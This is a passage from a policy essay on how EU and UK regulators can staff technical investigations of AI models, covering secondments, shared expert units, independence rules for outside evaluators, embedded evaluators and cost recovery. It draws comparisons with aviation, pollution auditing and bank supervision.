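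The AI Office has since filled its senior posts. Matthieu Delescluse was appointed head of AI safety (MLex, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*), and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of computer science, is the scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Secondments, in which another organisation lends an employee for a fixed period, are quicker than permanent hiring. Universities and national authorities are the safest lenders. Under Article 75a of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can borrow whole investigative teams from national authorities that agree, though many of those authorities have no staff to spare. An engineer on loan from a developer would bring more recent knowledge, but would have to avoid cases about that employer and its competitors, which could be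 almost every case.

### One technical unit for several agencies

Most national authorities will seldom need an engineer who can fine-tune a large model, so employing several in each of the 27 countries would be wasteful. A shared unit could serve them all, and its staff would see enough cases to get good at the work.

The EU already has part of such a unit in its Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts also advise national authorities that ask for help. If each member gave 20 days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 person-days, enough for the technical work of three investigations. The usable total would be lower in practice, because not every AI expert knows how to run an evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

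The UK could do something similar by lending the AI Security Institute's staff to Ofcom. But developers give the institute early access voluntarily, and they may give less of it if its engineers later appear as expert witnesses against them. The institute could keep a separate enforcement team with no access to what companies have shared in confidence. That would protect the voluntary work but give up some of the savings from sharing staff.

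Contractors can build tools before a case begins. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office has put €9.08 million of outside technical help out to tender in six lots. Five cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covers software for evaluating agents. A ready-made test environment could save weeks in each investigation, but the Office's staff would still have to decide what to test and whether to believe the result.

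### Outside experts and the independence test

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use ordinary procurement. A standing list makes sense because checking an expert's background takes time, during which logs may disappear.

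In its implementing regulation, the European Commission sets out what it must consider when it judges independence:

- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider;
- whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before;
- whether the expert has had contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

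Each expert also has to declare their interests, and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

The Commission has to take these facts into account, but none of them automatically disqualifies anyone. This flexibility is necessary because most people who know how to evaluate leading models learned by working with the companies that make them. METR, for example, finished its inquiry at OpenAI in August 2026, so a check in July 2027 covering the previous 12 months would still include that agreement. METR took no payment, but a contract doesn't have to involve money, and its free use of OpenAI's models might count as a shared resource. METR has also worked inside Anthropic, so a strict ban on recent contracts would exclude one of the most experienced evaluators from cases against either company.

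An academic with no such contracts would pass easily, but may never have tested an agent on the scale that a case requires. Previous work for the Commission also counts in the assessment, presumably because an expert who depends on repeat appointments may tell officials what they want to hear. If the Commission applied this criterion strictly too, fewer experts would be eligible after each case.

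A workable compromise is to bar experts who have recently worked with the company under investigation, accept others with full disclosure, and pair an experienced evaluator with an academic who has no industry ties. Officials should write the conclusions themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for private auditors, including cooling-off periods for people who move between a company and an auditor in either direction. They also suggest consortia of small organisations with different skills.

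The regulation limits how far a company can use this test to delay a case. The Commission may dismiss an expert after a provider's complaint only if the complaint "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. It can also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change or whose security lapses. These detailed rules cover evaluations of models. For investigations of AI systems, Article 75a requires only that outside experts be independent.

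### What happened when other regulators relied on industry

Aircraft certification is the best-known warning about the risks of relying on companies to check their own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees check much of a new aircraft on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA officials oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about when the software could operate.

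In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work said they had perceived undue pressure. They worked for Boeing, whose managers wanted the aircraft on time. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who does this work and prohibited managers from interfering with the employees who do it.

Congress did not end the arrangement, partly because the alternative is expensive. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The agency had also used delegation for decades while flying became much safer. The 737 MAX case is therefore a reason to give a regulator enough staff to check what its delegates tell it, but not a reason to stop using industry's engineers altogether.

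How auditors are chosen and paid also affects how accurately they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

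The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. It's still strong evidence for skilled-person reviews in which the regulator picks the expert, even if the company pays. A full technical review of a model could cost several times more than the FCA's recent insurance reviews, but it would be a small expense for a large developer.

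### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator can also get expertise by placing evaluators inside developers permanently. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Like the OCC's resident examiners, an embedded evaluator would already know the company's systems when an investigation began. Placing two evaluators at each of six developers would require only 12 staff.

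Inspectors stationed at a company may come to see things as the company does. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant, limits this risk by moving them after several years. Both agencies pay their own inspectors and have a legal right to be on site, whereas evaluators at AI companies have so far needed the company's permission.

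It seems sensible to use embedded officials for routine supervision and assign formal investigations to other people, because an embedded official may have to be a witness, for example if the company says it told the regulator about a problem in March. Embedding would also require some developers to accept foreign officials in their offices, and an agency cannot force a company in another country to do this.

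### Recovering the cost

Article 75a allows the AI Office to recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement from a company, including human and technical resources. This could pay for the most expensive parts of a case, but it has three limits. The article covers cases about AI systems, but not cases about a model alone. The Office can recover costs only for instances of non-compliance, so it must pay for any case in which the company is found to have complied. The Office also receives the money only at the end of a case, although it needs engineers from the start.

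If the Office ran five system investigations at $2 million each and found a breach in two, it could reclaim $4 million of the $10 million it spent. An agency that relied on this income would also have a financial reason to find breaches, and companies would point this out in court.

An annual fee avoids both problems. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms already pay the Commission for their supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Banks' fees also fund the OCC. A fee can create a different kind of dependence if companies can choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the savings bank Washington Mutual supplied at least 12% of the income of the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which was slow to act against it. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU cannot choose another regulator, so this danger is smaller for the AI Office.

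### Whether capacity should come before new powers

Some people would build up agencies before giving them more powers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act's enforcement depends on talent in the AI Office and the national authorities, and notes that the division of responsibility for agents between the Office's two units is unclear. A power that nobody can use may do harm, since companies learn to ignore it and politicians may think they have solved the problem. The UK's experience supports this view. Its institute, which had no law to enforce, hired faster than the AI Office, and researchers may have preferred testing models to writing legal documents.

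The opposite view is that governments pay for staff only once an agency has a legal duty to perform. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the Office planned to hire 53 more people because it was about to take on more enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out new systems under supervision. In that case the new duties came first, but the Office was slow to fill the planned posts, as the numbers from August show.

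Legal powers also let a regulator get information that expertise alone cannot. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even the training-data summary that the Act already required. The Office could not enforce the rules for another five months, and more engineers would not have changed the providers' hesitancy. The UK institute gets very good access by consent, but it would have the same difficulty with a company that had something to hide.

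Whether an agency needs staff and equipment before it gets a power probably depends on the power. Two lawyers can write a preservation order in a day, so withholding that power until the agency has a laboratory would only lose evidence. Demands for documents require somewhat more technical knowledge, which a small team can supply. The argument for building capacity first is strongest for compulsory testing, because a badly designed test can wrongly clear a model or give the company easy grounds for appeal. But recruiting a testing team takes a year or more, and few good engineers will join one that has no prospect of getting access to the models. A legislature could pass the testing power and its budget together and have the power take effect about a year later.
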